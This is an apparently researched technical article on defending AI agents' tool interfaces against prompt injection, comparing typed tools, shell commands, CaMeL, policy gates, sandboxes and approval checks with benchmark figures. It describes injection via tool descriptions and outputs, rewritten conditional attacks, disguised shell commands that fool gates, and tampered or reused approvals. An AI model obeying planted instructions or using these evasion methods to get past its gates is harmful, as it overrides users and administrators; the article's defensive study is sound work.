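A typed tool's schema describes its inputs, but the developer writes the code that uses them separately. If that code builds a shell command from those inputs, command injection is possible again. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial platform whose custom tools each had a JSON input schema with unrestricted Python code behind it. Pillar Security found a related flaw, since fixed, in the coding agent OpenCode, which passed a value from an outside server to a shell (The Hacker News, *OpenCode Flaw Lets Malicious MCP Servers Execute Code During Sign-In*, 2026).

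If the harness enforces the schema for typed calls, the model cannot use a tool that is not on the list or add a field that the schema lacks. If the tool's code also passes each value only to functions that treat it as data, no character in the value can become a command or an option. Even when both conditions hold, the model can still choose the wrong tool or the wrong values.

### Instructions in the tool's own description

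Typed tools also let an attacker put text in the tool description, which the model reads before it decides what to call. If the tool comes from someone else's MCP server, its description does too, and may contain injected instructions.

Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, measured how much an injection's location matters by giving 13 models the same tasks twice, with an identical instruction planted either in a tool's output or in its description. Attacks on Gemini-3-Flash succeeded 8.8% of the time through the output and 74.6% through the description. GPT-4.1 showed the reverse pattern, with 54.9% through the output and 6.8% through the description. In 35 of the 78 possible pairs of models, the model that was safer in one test was less safe in the other.

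For most models, testing outputs alone missed little. It understated a model's worse result by a median of 1.4 percentage points. The average was 9.1 points, but Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.4 account for much of that. Repeating the user's request, or marking outside text as untrusted, worked much better against planted outputs than against planted descriptions, while a filter that took the descriptions into account suppressed both.

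### How often attacks succeed against 2026 models

Sakib and colleagues built their experiment on AgentDojo, a test environment that Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024 and that many later studies have extended. AgentDojo gives a model typed tools in four simulated settings: banking, travel, office work and the chat service Slack. Each run pairs a user's task with a planted instruction that has a different goal. Researchers report the attack success rate (the share of runs that achieve the planted goal) and utility (the share that complete the user's task), and one run can count toward both.

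An attack in an injection test usually succeeds by getting the model to make a valid call that the user did not want. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) counts an attack as successful when the model calls the harmful tool with arguments that fit the schema. Plain planted commands now rarely succeed. In that paper, they worked at most 0.1% of the time in every category of goal, except against Llama-3.1-8B, a small older model, where they worked 13.4% of the time overall.

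Chang and colleagues found the same with GPT-5.6 Luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, which resisted all 40 attacks in a sample from AgentDojo's office setting and completed all 40 user tasks. They then had another model rewrite the attacks so that the injected instructions took effect only under a stated condition, stayed on the topic of the user's task, and changed only the content of calls the agent already had reason to make. The rewritten attacks succeeded against Luna in 7 of the 40 cases.

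Other successors to AgentDojo let the attacker adapt. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes a version in which a second model revises its attack for up to six rounds, stopping if it succeeds. In *AutoDojo* (2026), AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time against DeepSeek-v4-Pro without any defence. Adding PIGuard, a filter for planted instructions, reduced that rate to zero, but ordinary task completion fell from 89.5% to 54.4%, and attacks generated by AutoDojo still succeeded 8.2% of the time.

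Model developers publish their own figures. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* (2026) and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) give results for Claude Opus 5 on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's averages for its own tests, where the injected instructions are in material the agent processes.

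| Model | Attacks | Success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 40 original AgentDojo cases | 0% | Chang and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | The same cases, rewritten | 17.5% | Chang and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI's indirect attacks | 2.94% | TechRepublic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect attacks | 3.77% | TechRepublic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | 20.0% | Schneier on Security |
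| Muse Spark | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | 16.5% | Schneier on Security |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | 2.0% | Schneier on Security |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, one attempt | 0.2% | Schneier on Security |

Luna appears three times with very different rates. Each rate depends on the attacks and on how many attempts the attacker gets, so none is a property of the model alone. Even at the lowest rate, 0.2% per attempt, an agent that read a thousand documents as hostile as the benchmark's would follow injected instructions in about two of them.

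Extra safeguards can lower the rate further. The Decoder reports that in Anthropic's browser tests, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 3.7% of the time without added protection and in none of 129 scenarios with it. The protection scans incoming text for hidden instructions and, separately, blocks dangerous actions before they run. A true success rate of 1% or 2% could still easily produce zero successes in 129 scenarios.

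The risk also depends on how much the user's request leaves the agent to decide. *AutoDojo* sorted user tasks on this basis. In the banking setting, with the older Gemini-2.5-Flash and no defence, attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the action open and 13.9% when the user specified everything. For example, a planted sentence can determine far more of what the agent does if the user writes "deal with this ticket" than if the user writes "Clear logs older than 30 days from `/var/log/app`".

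### CaMeL: planning before reading

The defences so far try to make the model, or a separate filter, better at recognising planted instructions. CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning; Debenedetti et al., 2025) instead keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do.

*CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, explains how the parts work together. A planning model receives only the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. A second, quarantined model reads the untrusted material, but it has no tools and can return only the information specified in the plan. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and makes the tool calls.

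If a user asks the agent to clear the old logs from the directory named in ticket 4127, a simplified plan might look like this:

```python
ticket = read_ticket(4127)
directory = extract(ticket, "log directory to clear")
delete_old_logs(directory, 30)
```

The `extract` line calls the quarantined model. A sentence planted in the ticket cannot add a fourth line or replace the deletion with an email, because the planner finished the plan before anything read the ticket. But the sentence can still change the value of `directory`.

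CaMeL records where every value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, its interpreter checks the values and their records against a policy, written as a short Python function. A policy for `delete_old_logs` could accept a directory that the user typed and refuse one that came from a ticket.

All this depends on typed calls. The interpreter can apply a policy to `directory` because it is a separate argument with its own record of where the value came from. If the agent's only tool were `bash`, the plan would build a single command string partly from the ticket. The interpreter could record that the string came partly from untrusted text, but it would need to parse the command to find out what that text controlled.

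The log plan also shows where the cost comes from. The user wanted the agent to take the directory from the ticket, so a policy that refuses ticket data blocks the real task together with the attack. Estimates of how much this matters differ widely. In *The Framing Gap* (2026), CaMeL stopped every one of 210 attacks on an agent built on Llama-3.1-8B, and the agent produced an adequate summary in nine of ten runs on clean pages. The task was to summarise a web page, which takes the same plan whatever the page contains, and the paper itself calls this a friendly case. On the rewritten AgentDojo cases, Chang and colleagues measured much heavier losses:

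| Defence, with GPT-5.6 Luna | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 1 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| PromptArmor, a model that removes planted instructions | 3 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| DeBERTa, a small detector of planted instructions | 3 of 40 | 16 of 40 |

CaMeL's lead in security over PromptArmor is two cases, too few to rank them, while the gap in completed tasks is 25.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes this drawback as comparatively modest and expects it to shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. That is plausible for tasks where the planner can foresee what the material might contain and write a branch for each possibility, but less so for open-ended requests such as "deal with this ticket", where the right steps depend on text the planner must not read. AutoDojo's attacks also succeeded most often on open-ended requests, so CaMeL's drawback is likely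 to be greatest where an agent most needs protection.

CaMeL applies its policies as the plan runs, so it may refuse the third step after the first two have already changed something. *CaMeLoT* addresses this by checking properties of the plan before it starts. Chang and colleagues point out that defences based on the source of data also depend on correct labels. For example, a coworker's email counts as trusted even if the coworker is the attacker. An agent with long-term memory may also save an instruction from an untrusted document and treat it as trusted in a later session, so the system needs controls on what the agent may write to its memory.

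## Which policy rules can be enforced on each interface?

CaMeL's interpreter tracks where each value in a call came from. Most policy gates receive only one proposed action, perhaps look up a few facts about the system, and check whether the action complies with an administrator's rules.

A gate can enforce a rule only if every action that could break the rule passes through the gate, and the gate has enough information to decide whether a particular action would break it. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes an agent runtime built around the first condition. The runtime treats each tool call as a proposal, which the host application authorises according to a permission mode and, where necessary, a user's confirmation. The paper claims no formal guarantee of safety.

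An administrator can easily break the first condition by accident, for example by writing careful rules for `delete_old_logs` but also giving the agent a `bash` tool. The model can then delete the same files through `bash`, where those rules don't apply. Shi, He and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Progent* that their own system has a related gap, because a gate between an agent and its MCP servers cannot check tools built into the agent.

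The choice of interface mostly affects the second condition.

### A rule about files, and a gate that receives text or values

A policy rule is a test that takes an action, its arguments and the current state of the system, and returns "allow" or "refuse". Suppose an administrator wants agents to delete only `.log` files under `/var/log/app`, only once they are more than 30 days old, and at most 1,000 at once. If *F* is the set of files that an action would delete, the rule allows the action when both of these statements are true:

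- Every file in *F* is under `/var/log/app`, has a name ending in `.log` and is more than 30 days old.
- *F* contains at most 1,000 files.

The gate has to infer *F*, what the action would delete, from a line of text or a pair of values, because none of the three interfaces provides *F* itself.

For arbitrary programs, no method of inference always works. Imagine a checker that could read any script and always say correctly whether running it would delete a file. Take any program that only performs a calculation, call it `job`, and put it in this script:

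```
./job
rm old.log
```

The script deletes `old.log` if `job` finishes, and deletes nothing if `job` runs forever. A perfect checker would have to determine whether `job` finishes in order to predict whether the script deletes the file. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every possible program, so a perfect checker cannot exist.

A gate can still be safe if it refuses every script it cannot analyse, but it will then refuse some harmless ones. If it allows scripts it cannot analyse, it will let some harmful ones run.

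In practice, a command's text often omits the necessary information, even when Turing's result isn't the obstacle. The command `make clean` runs whatever commands the project's build file lists under "clean". A `find` command that begins with `"$LOGDIR"` searches a directory whose name is stored in a variable and doesn't appear in the line. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) note in *Tether* that a single command that runs a Python script can read files and contact other machines in ways that are hard to predict from its text.

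A gate could accept only commands with predictable effects. For example, it could require `find`, a literal absolute path, `-name '*.log'`, `-mtime` with a number, and `-delete`, in that order. But this makes the shell equivalent to a command template, except that the model must also correctly reproduce the part a developer would have written in the template, every time.

### What a typed tool's contract adds

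A contract is a statement of what a function does with its arguments. For `delete_old_logs`, the contract could be that every file the function deletes is under `directory`, has a name ending in `.log`, and is more than `older_than_days` days old.

With this contract, the gate only needs to check that `directory` is `/var/log/app` or somewhere below it, and that `older_than_days` is at least 30. If both checks pass, every deleted file will satisfy the first part of the administrator's rule. The gate doesn't need to inspect the files themselves, so the number of files doesn't matter.

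The conclusion depends on the function's code, so someone has to review the function whenever it changes. If a developer removes the `.log` test by mistake, the gate will approve the same calls as before, but the function will delete every old file in the directory.

A template has a contract too, made up of the fixed arguments and the documentation for `find`. For the directory and the age, a gate can check the template's two values in the same way as the typed call's. Here is how the rule fares on each interface:

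| Part of the rule | Shell text | Template | Typed call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under `/var/log/app` | Decidable if the path is literal and the gate understands the command | Decidable from the directory value | Decidable from the directory value |
| Only `.log` files | Decidable if the gate understands `find` expressions | Fixed by the developer | Fixed by the developer |
| More than 30 days old | Decidable if the gate also checks the order of the tests | Decidable from the age value | Decidable from the age value |
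| At most 1,000 files | Not in the text | Not in the values | Not in the values |

The directory check requires some system state even for a typed call. A path can contain a symbolic link, which redirects to another location, so the gate has to resolve the path before comparing it. Someone could also change the link between the check and the deletion.

The number of files appears in no argument on any interface. It depends on how many old logs are in the directory at that moment. A gate could run the same search without deleting and count the results, but the directory might change before the real command runs. A more reliable place for the limit is inside the typed function:

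```python
def delete_old_logs(directory, older_than_days):
    cutoff = time.time() - older_than_days * 86400
    old = [p for p in Path(directory).rglob("*.log")
           if p.is_file() and p.stat().st_mtime < cutoff]
    if len(old) > 1000:
        raise ValueError(f"{len(old)} files match, limit is 1000")
    for path in old:
        path.unlink()
```

The function lists the matching files, counts them and deletes only those files, so a log that passes the age limit after the list is made cannot push the total over 1,000. The log-deletion template has no such check, because `find` deletes each file as soon as it matches.

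### Checking shell text by pattern and by parsing

Many agents need a shell anyway, so developers have built gates that try to filter its commands. The simplest gates compare a command's text with a list of patterns. A pattern that refuses any line containing `rm` would block `echo "confirm backup"`, because "confirm" contains `rm`. It would allow the log-deletion command, which deletes files without using `rm`.

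A parser improves on this by using the shell's grammar to divide the line into programs, arguments and operators. A gate can then distinguish a program called `rm` from a word that contains the same letters. It can also apply rules such as "if the program is `find` and its arguments include `-delete`, every starting directory must be under `/var/log/app`".

A rule about file age has to account for the order of the tests in a `find` expression and for any "or" that makes the age test optional. A parser can identify `"$LOGDIR"` as a variable, but the gate would need the shell's current state to determine which directory it refers to.

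The gate's parser must also interpret each command the same way as the shell that runs it. *Coding-Agenten* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes October 2026 security advisories about two coding agents whose approval checks read some commands differently from the shell. *GuardFall* (Ben Simon, 2026), a wider survey for the security firm Adversa AI, found that ten of eleven open-source agents could be made to run destructive commands, in some cases only when a sandbox or human approval was switched off.

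### Weighing evidence about a command: CARE

CARE, the command filter from Liu, Zhang and colleagues, combines parsing with several other kinds of evidence to estimate whether a command is dangerous, rather than determining whether it breaks an exact rule.

It first rewrites the command in a standard form, for instance by removing a wrapper that only starts another shell and making quoting consistent. It does this without running anything, and keeps the original text alongside the new version.

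It then computes four scores between 0 and 1:

- Structure: whether the command contains risky constructions, such as sending text to a program that will execute it.
- Meaning: what kind of program the command runs. Listing files scores 0, and fetching data over the network scores 0.40.
- Paths: which files the command refers to, and whether it reads or writes them. Reading a system settings file scores 0.10, and writing to one scores 0.70.
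- Known patterns: whether the command matches any of 139 rules, 123 of which come from public catalogues of attack techniques.

CARE multiplies the structure score by 0.1 and each of the other scores by 0.3, then adds the results. It allows a command if the total is below 0.15, refuses it if the total is 0.35 or higher, and treats anything in between as doubtful. CARE refuses a doubtful command if any one piece of evidence against it is strong, such as a write to a protected path. It sends the remaining doubtful commands to a language model, with instructions to refuse when uncertain.

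Liu and colleagues give the example of a developer copying a finished build to another machine with `rsync`, a file-transfer program. The command scores 0 for both structure and paths, 0.40 for meaning and 0.75 for known patterns. The weighted total is 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.345, just below the threshold for refusal. The command goes to the language model, which correctly allows it.

The main test used 220 dangerous commands and 329 safe ones. The F1 score in the table combines the share of dangerous commands that a check refuses with the share of its refusals that are correct.

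| Check | Dangerous commands caught | Safe commands refused | F1 | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 text patterns | 17.27% | 0% | 29.46% | 0.01 ms |
| A language model judging every command | 67.27% | 11.25% | 73.09% | 45.90 ms |
| Granite Guardian, IBM's safety classifier | 82.27% | 45.90% | 65.58% | 17.25 ms |
| CARE without its language model | 75.91% | 1.82% | 84.99% | 0.34 ms |
| CARE | 75.91% | 0.91% | 85.64% | 2.32 ms |

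CARE is fast because it rarely calls the model. Of the 549 commands, 117 were doubtful and only 23 reached the model. It allowed three of these, all harmless `rsync` transfers. When Liu and colleagues removed the meaning score from the version without a model, its F1 fell to 58.31%. Removing the structure score lowered it only to 83.20%. Knowing what a program does therefore mattered much more than analysing the command's structure.

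CARE still missed 53 of the 220 dangerous commands. Its lead over the 22 text patterns also depends on the kind of command. On a set of published exploit code, the patterns reached an F1 of 81.52%, compared with 66.33% for CARE.

In another test, Liu and colleagues gave a language model prompts with harmful aims, then ran the 600 commands it wrote in a sandbox. CARE reduced the share that ran successfully from 74.83% with no guard to 52.50%. Without its language model, CARE reduced the share further, to 37.33%, because the model had allowed some commands that the scores alone would have blocked. The same model had written the commands, which may have made it more likely to accept them. A model from another developer might do better, but Liu and colleagues did not test one.

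The share of CARE's refusals that are mistaken also depends on how common dangerous commands are. In the main test, 40% of commands were dangerous, far more than an ordinary agent would produce. Liu and colleagues calculate that if 1% were dangerous, CARE would stop about 76 dangerous commands in every 10,000, miss 24 and refuse about 90 safe ones. More than half of its refusals would be mistakes.

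CARE is of little use for the administrator's log rule, even when it works well, because its published scoring categories cover program types and sensitive locations but not file age. It would probably give the log command the same score with `-mtime +3` as with `-mtime +30`.

### A language model as the gate

Claude Code has an Auto Mode, in which a second model reviews proposed actions so the user doesn't have to approve each one. A model can apply a policy written in ordinary language and take the user's request into account, so it is more flexible than a fixed set of scores.

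Sistla and colleagues tested Auto Mode, running on Claude Sonnet 5, on recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks. The recordings included 344 runs with an attack and 1,590 without. With its default rules, Auto Mode caught 91.6% of the attacks and wrongly blocked 9.7% of the harmless runs. The rate of wrongly blocked runs was 5.7% on one benchmark and 35.3% on the other.

They then gave Auto Mode their full written policy, including which files were sensitive and which machines the agent could contact. It now blocked only 3.5% of harmless runs but caught slightly fewer attacks (89.2%). The policy listed the permitted network addresses, but the model sometimes allowed requests to other addresses. Ordinary code can check an address against a list without making that mistake. Auto Mode could also give different verdicts when it checked the same recording more than once.

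Auto Mode also missed attacks inside scripts when the command line didn't show what the script would do. A more capable model would not solve this by itself, because the text it reviews doesn't contain that information.

### Exact rules over typed arguments

With typed calls, a gate can compare values directly. Cedar, an open-source authorisation language from Amazon, describes each request by who makes it, which action they want to perform, and on what. The log rule, apart from the file count, could look like this:

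```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"maintenance",
  action == Action::"DeleteOldLogs",
  resource == Directory::"/var/log/app"
) when {
  context.older_than_days >= 30
};
```

Cedar denies any call that no rule permits, so a call with 7 days fails, and so does a call for the billing logs. For simplicity, this version permits only the one directory, not its subdirectories.

Progent applies the same approach to agents and adds a way to write and change the rules during a task. Each rule names a tool, says whether to allow or forbid it, and gives conditions on its arguments. Progent checks the "forbid" rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows. When it blocks a call, it returns an explanation to the agent, which can try something else.

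Shi and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first, the policy allows only a search for that email. In the email, Alice asks for a summary of recent emails to be posted to the user's Slack account. The agent needs permission to read emails and post messages, so a language model proposes new rules. After the agent looks up the account name, the model narrows the Slack rule to that recipient. One of the emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the call, and the agent then posts the summary.

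A language model writes these rules, so a planted instruction could influence them. Progent therefore compares every proposed policy with the current one. If the new policy allows no tool call that the current one refuses, it is a narrowing, and Progent applies it automatically. Any other change requires approval. In the log example, raising the minimum age from 30 days to 60 would take effect automatically, while lowering it to 7 would need approval.

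Progent makes the comparison with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true at once. The solver in effect checks whether any call exists that the new policy allows and the old one refuses. This works because Progent's rules contain only simple conditions on values, such as comparisons, membership of a list and text patterns. A similar comparison is impossible for rules about what arbitrary shell scripts do, for the same reason that the perfect deletion checker is impossible.

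Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o, a model from 2024:

| Test | Attacks that succeeded without Progent | With Progent |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| ASB, another test of planted instructions | 70.3% | 3.9% |

Agents completed about as many user tasks as before. In these tests, Progent approved every change to the policy automatically, which removes the protection the solver is meant to provide. On AgentDojo, even the initial policy, written before the agent read any untrusted text, reduced successful attacks to 2.5%. Only 6% of the later changes were expansions, so asking a person to approve them would take little work. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded.

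The size of the improvement depends partly on the age of the model. Only 6.8% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4 without Progent, and 0.5% with it. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of tools the task needed. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could have told them apart without knowing which tools to trust.

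*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, which people find hard to write. It also warns that planted text could lead Progent to relax its own rules. The solver addresses this second problem if someone carefully reviews any expansion of the policy. But it can only show that a new policy is no broader than the old one, which may already have been too broad, so the first problem remains.

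### Rules that run code of their own

AgentSpec, a rule language for agents, gives up automatic comparison in return for rules that can examine more. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, divide each rule into a trigger, a check and a response. Their first example concerns bank transfers: when the agent is about to make one, the system checks whether the recipient is a family member, and if not, it asks the user to confirm. A rule for the file count could take the same form:

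```
rule @confirm_large_deletion
trigger delete_old_logs
check
  more_than_1000_matches
enforce
  user_inspection
end
```

`more_than_1000_matches` is a Python function that can count the matching files before the deletion, so AgentSpec can express the part of the log rule that doesn't appear in any argument. But because the check can be any Python code, a solver can no longer compare policies in general. Anyone reviewing a rule must also read the function.

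Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on an agent with named actions and on one that writes programs. The first controls a household robot through actions such as `find`, `pick` and `pour`. Before the robot pours water, a rule checks whether the target is on a list of things that may get wet, which includes a houseplant but not a laptop. With the rules in place, the robot carried out none of the hazardous instructions in the test, and its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%.

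The second agent's main action is running Python code, so the checks have to search the program's source text, for example for a web address that isn't on an approved list. The rules stopped over 90% of unsafe runs. Wang and colleagues wrote them from descriptions of the same risks that the test contained, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the rules would work against risks nobody has described. They acknowledge that tracing how data moves through a program would make the check more accurate. Comparing the two agents' rules shows how much simpler a rule is when the action has a name and a target, but the agents' scores don't measure the effect of the interface because the tasks and rules were different.

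In both settings, the checks took only a few milliseconds.

Letting a language model write the rules worked less well. For the robot, one generated rule banned all pouring, which would also stop it from watering a plant. For the code agent, some generated rules covered only the sensitive files named in the examples, not similar ones.

### Sequences of permitted calls

A rule that checks each call separately can fail to achieve its purpose even when every call complies. If the agent calls `delete_old_logs` on ten subdirectories with 1,000 old logs each, every call stays within the limit, but together they delete 10,000 files. To prevent this, the gate has to keep a running total. A typed function can return the number of files it deleted for the gate to add up. The `find` command in the shell version prints nothing when it succeeds, so the gate would have to get the count another way.

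Sistla and colleagues use a longer example to compare policy languages. A company wants to keep its inventory file private but lets an agent upload status reports to an outside site. The agent uploads a report, copies the inventory over the report file, and uploads the report file again. The two upload requests are identical, but the second leaks the inventory because of the copy made in between.

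They wrote rules for this case in three existing systems. OpenShell, from the chipmaker Nvidia, limits which files and network addresses an agent can use. Cedar evaluates each request separately. Dogwood, from Amazon Web Services, extends Cedar with conditions on earlier calls. The table shows what each set of rules would do:

| Rules written in | First upload | Upload after the copy |
|---|---|---|
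| OpenShell | Allowed | Allowed |
| Cedar | Allowed | Allowed |
| Dogwood, with typed file tools | Allowed | Refused if the copy took place in the last 24 hours |
| Dogwood, with a general shell tool | Allowed | Refused only if the earlier command matches the rule's text exactly |

With typed tools, the record of the copy has separate fields for the source and the destination. The Dogwood rule can block an upload if an earlier `CopyFile` call copied the inventory to the uploaded file and no `WriteFile` call has replaced that file's contents since. With the shell tool, the record is a single string. Dogwood can match an earlier command only by its full text or by a wildcard that matches anything, so the rule has to include the exact text of one copy command and misses any other command that copies the file.

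Even with typed tools, the rule for a single copy doesn't apply if the agent copies the inventory to a temporary file and then copies that file over the report. More rules can cover longer chains, but the number of patterns grows quickly. With *m* kinds of action that can copy data, covering chains of up to *k* copies takes *m* + *m*² + … + *m*ᵏ patterns, or 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 for three kinds of action and up to three copies. A single broad rule could block uploads of any file written after the agent read the inventory, but it would also block reports that have nothing to do with the inventory.

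Sistla and colleagues wrote this comparison to show the need for their own system, Tether, which instead gives each file a sensitivity label that its copies inherit. They chose the example and wrote rules for it, but took no measurements. Readers can still check the central point from the rules themselves: a rule can refer to the source and destination of any copy if the record is typed, but only to the words of a command if it is a shell record.

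A shell can also log the files each command reads and writes. Amazon's Strands Box combines Dogwood with such a shell, so a rule can refer to those files however the command is written. The shell logs file access only for commands that Amazon has built into it, and other programs run without this log.

### What a sandbox enforces on every interface

A sandbox that gives the agent write access only to `/var/log/app` enforces the location part of the log rule on every interface. The operating system checks each deletion when it happens, after the shell has replaced variables with their values, and it resolves symbolic links itself. The limit also applies to programs that a command starts indirectly, such as those a build file runs.

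The other parts of the rule are harder to express this way. On Unix-like systems, permission to delete a file normally depends on write access to the directory that contains it, not on the file's name, its age or how many files the agent has already deleted.

An administrator can sometimes arrange files so that a location rule also enforces another condition. Suppose a scheduled job, outside the agent's control, moves logs to `/var/log/app/old` once they are more than 30 days old. If the agent can write only to that directory, the sandbox also enforces the age limit for shell commands, templates and typed calls. The limit of 1,000 files would still need a check inside the tool or a gate that counts files.

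Some requirements depend on meaning that no argument or file permission captures. Sistla and colleagues give the example of an agent that makes a malicious change to code it is allowed to edit. A 40-day-old log that an investigator still needs also satisfies every condition of the administrator's rule, so an agent with permission to clear old logs can delete it through any of the three interfaces.

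## What did a test of command strings and structured requests find?

The system in Jing's study accepts both arbitrary command strings and structured requests from a fixed list of operations, which are close to typed tool calls. Jing's test gives useful evidence about gates and sandboxes, but it doesn't settle which interface is safer because it did not use the same set of attacks on both.

The system has four parts. A planner drafts each action, and a policy gate judges it. An executor checks the approval again and runs the action, and an auditor later reviews the log. Jing wrote 313 test cases and froze the set before evaluating any version of the system:

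- 54 ordinary tasks
- 74 openly dangerous operations
- 122 attempts to disguise a forbidden action, in 15 families
- 31 attempts to change an action after approval or misuse the approval
- 32 faults, such as a missing policy file

### What each layer stopped

Jing compared eight variants, from an agent with no controls to the complete system inside a sandbox. The main score is the share of disguised attacks that a variant permits, excluding five of the 122 that could never have run on the test machine.

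| Variant | Form of request | Attacks permitted | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | Strings | 115 of 117 | 98.3% | 94.0–99.5% |
| Gate on strings | Strings | 51 of 117 | 43.6% | 35.0–52.6% |
| Structured requests only | Structured | 4 of 18 | 22.2% | 9.0–45.2% |
| Full architecture | Both | 36 of 117 | 30.8% | 23.1–39.6% |
| Full architecture and sandbox | Both | 9 of 117 | 7.7% | 4.1–14.0% |

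The gate stopped 64 attacks that direct execution allowed, the full architecture stopped another 15, and the sandbox stopped 27 of the remaining 36. The share of dangerous operations wrongly allowed fell less, from 31.1% with the gate on strings to 29.7% with the full architecture and 23.0% with the sandbox.

"Permitted" includes every case in which the gate asked for approval, because Jing assumes that the agent approves its own requests. That is sensible for an unattended agent, but an attentive person would refuse some of those requests, which would lower the rates.

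### Why 22.2% does not show that structured requests are safer

Four of the 18 attacks on structured requests succeeded, about half the 43.6% rate for the gate on strings. At that rate, about eight of the 18 would have succeeded, so the apparent advantage amounts to about four attacks. The interval for structured requests also includes 43.6%.

The 18 cases are the ones that fit the structured form, so a larger sample of the same kind wouldn't fix the comparison. Most of the disguises depend on how someone writes a command, and a structured request leaves little room for that. Attacks that the form cannot express are left out of the calculation, although they could reasonably count in its favour. If all 99 of them counted as stopped, the share not stopped would be 4 of 117, or 3.4%.

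But 3.4% would be too generous, because the gate might allow a well-formed request for the same harmful result. To find out, a researcher would have to submit a structured version of each harmful goal. Jing warns against comparing the structured variant directly with the others.

The full architecture's 30.8% can't be used to compare the two forms either, because that variant accepts both and adds logging and stricter error handling to the gate. Only two steps in the sequence of variants change a single thing. One adds a check on approved files, and the other adds the sandbox.

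### A paired test of the sandbox

The 7.7% figure comes from a model of how the sandbox behaves, not from running all the attacks inside it. Jing therefore ran 94 of the disguised commands in the real sandbox:

| Outcome | Commands |
|---|---|
| Refused by the sandbox or shell | 57 |
| Refused because nobody was available to approve | 4 |
| Refused by the agent | 5 |
| Could not run in the test setup | 10 |
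| Ran without effect | 11 |
| Inconclusive | 2 |
| Ran and had an effect | 5 |

Excluding the cases that provide no evidence about the sandbox, 5 of 66 commands were effective, or 7.6%. This is close to the modelled 7.7% only by coincidence. The model also predicted five effective commands among the 94, but a different five. Three of the five commands that were actually effective deleted files inside the agent's own workspace, and scratch files that the agent had created contaminated the fourth case. The fifth command deleted a decoy file outside the workspace, which the sandbox should have prevented.

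The study's strongest result comes from running the same commands with the sandbox on and off. Of 88 usable pairs, 45 changed from executed to refused when the sandbox was on, and none changed the other way. If the sandbox made no difference, each change would be equally likely in either direction, and the chance of all 45 going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)⁴⁵, or about 6 in 100 trillion. The sandbox setting also controlled whether unapproved actions failed, so a few of the 45 changes may be due to the approval rule rather than the limits on files.

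The comparison of strings and structured requests lacks this pairing, in which each command serves as its own control, so differences in difficulty between cases cannot explain the result.

### Refused tasks, and models told to ask first

The complete system refused 6 of the 54 ordinary tasks, or 11.1%. The modelled figure was 11 because five tasks that only read files were wrongly counted as writing. The gate refused none of the tasks. All six refusals occurred because the gate allowed changes in the workspace and a temporary area, while the sandbox allowed them only in the session's working directory. An administrator could prevent these refusals by giving both the same list of directories.

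Jing also tested models whose only control was an instruction to seek explicit approval before any dangerous action. Three models judged 150 of the cases five times each, and the majority answer counted.

| Control | Harmless tasks not carried out | Disguised attacks permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to Claude Opus 5 | 1 of 30 | 53 of 59 |
| Instruction to DeepSeek-v4.1-Flash | 0 of 30 | 56 of 59 |
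| Instruction to GPT-6 Astra | 0 of 30 | 59 of 59 |
| Complete system with sandbox | 6 of 54 | 9 of 117 |

These results make the models look worse than they are, because the scoring again counts a request for approval as permission. GPT-6 Astra never refused a case, but it asked for approval in 32.7% of all its calls, which is what the instruction told it to do when an action was dangerous. Under the same rule, the table counts harmless tasks as carried out even when the model asked for confirmation, which hides the inconvenience of being asked. Claude Opus 5 asked in 28.0% of its calls about harmless tasks, and DeepSeek in 62.7%.

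Another result is more direct evidence against relying on an instruction. Even at the setting that should make a model's output most repeatable, the five answers to the same case agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time, depending on the model. A gate written in ordinary code gives the same answer to the same action every time, as long as its policy and records don't change.

### Approving the exact bytes

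Jing's first implementation checked that the request was the one the gate had approved, but not that the script was unchanged. For example, a person might approve an agent's script that deletes logs more than 30 days old. If another program changed the 30 to 3 before the script ran, the check would still pass, even though the person had not approved the changed script.

The repaired version computes a digest of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte of the file changes. The gate stores the digest with the approval, and the executor computes it again immediately before running the file. With the executor's check, the system blocked 28 of 31 changed or misused approvals (90.3%), up from 19 (61.3%). The check had no effect on the disguised attacks, where the approved file and the executed file are the same. In a test that executed the actions, two of seven altered scripts deleted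 a decoy file before the repair, and none of the seven ran after it.

An approval also has to become invalid after one use. An earlier version of the executor blocked only 77.8% of attempts to reuse an approval. After the executor began recording each approval as used, it blocked all such attempts.

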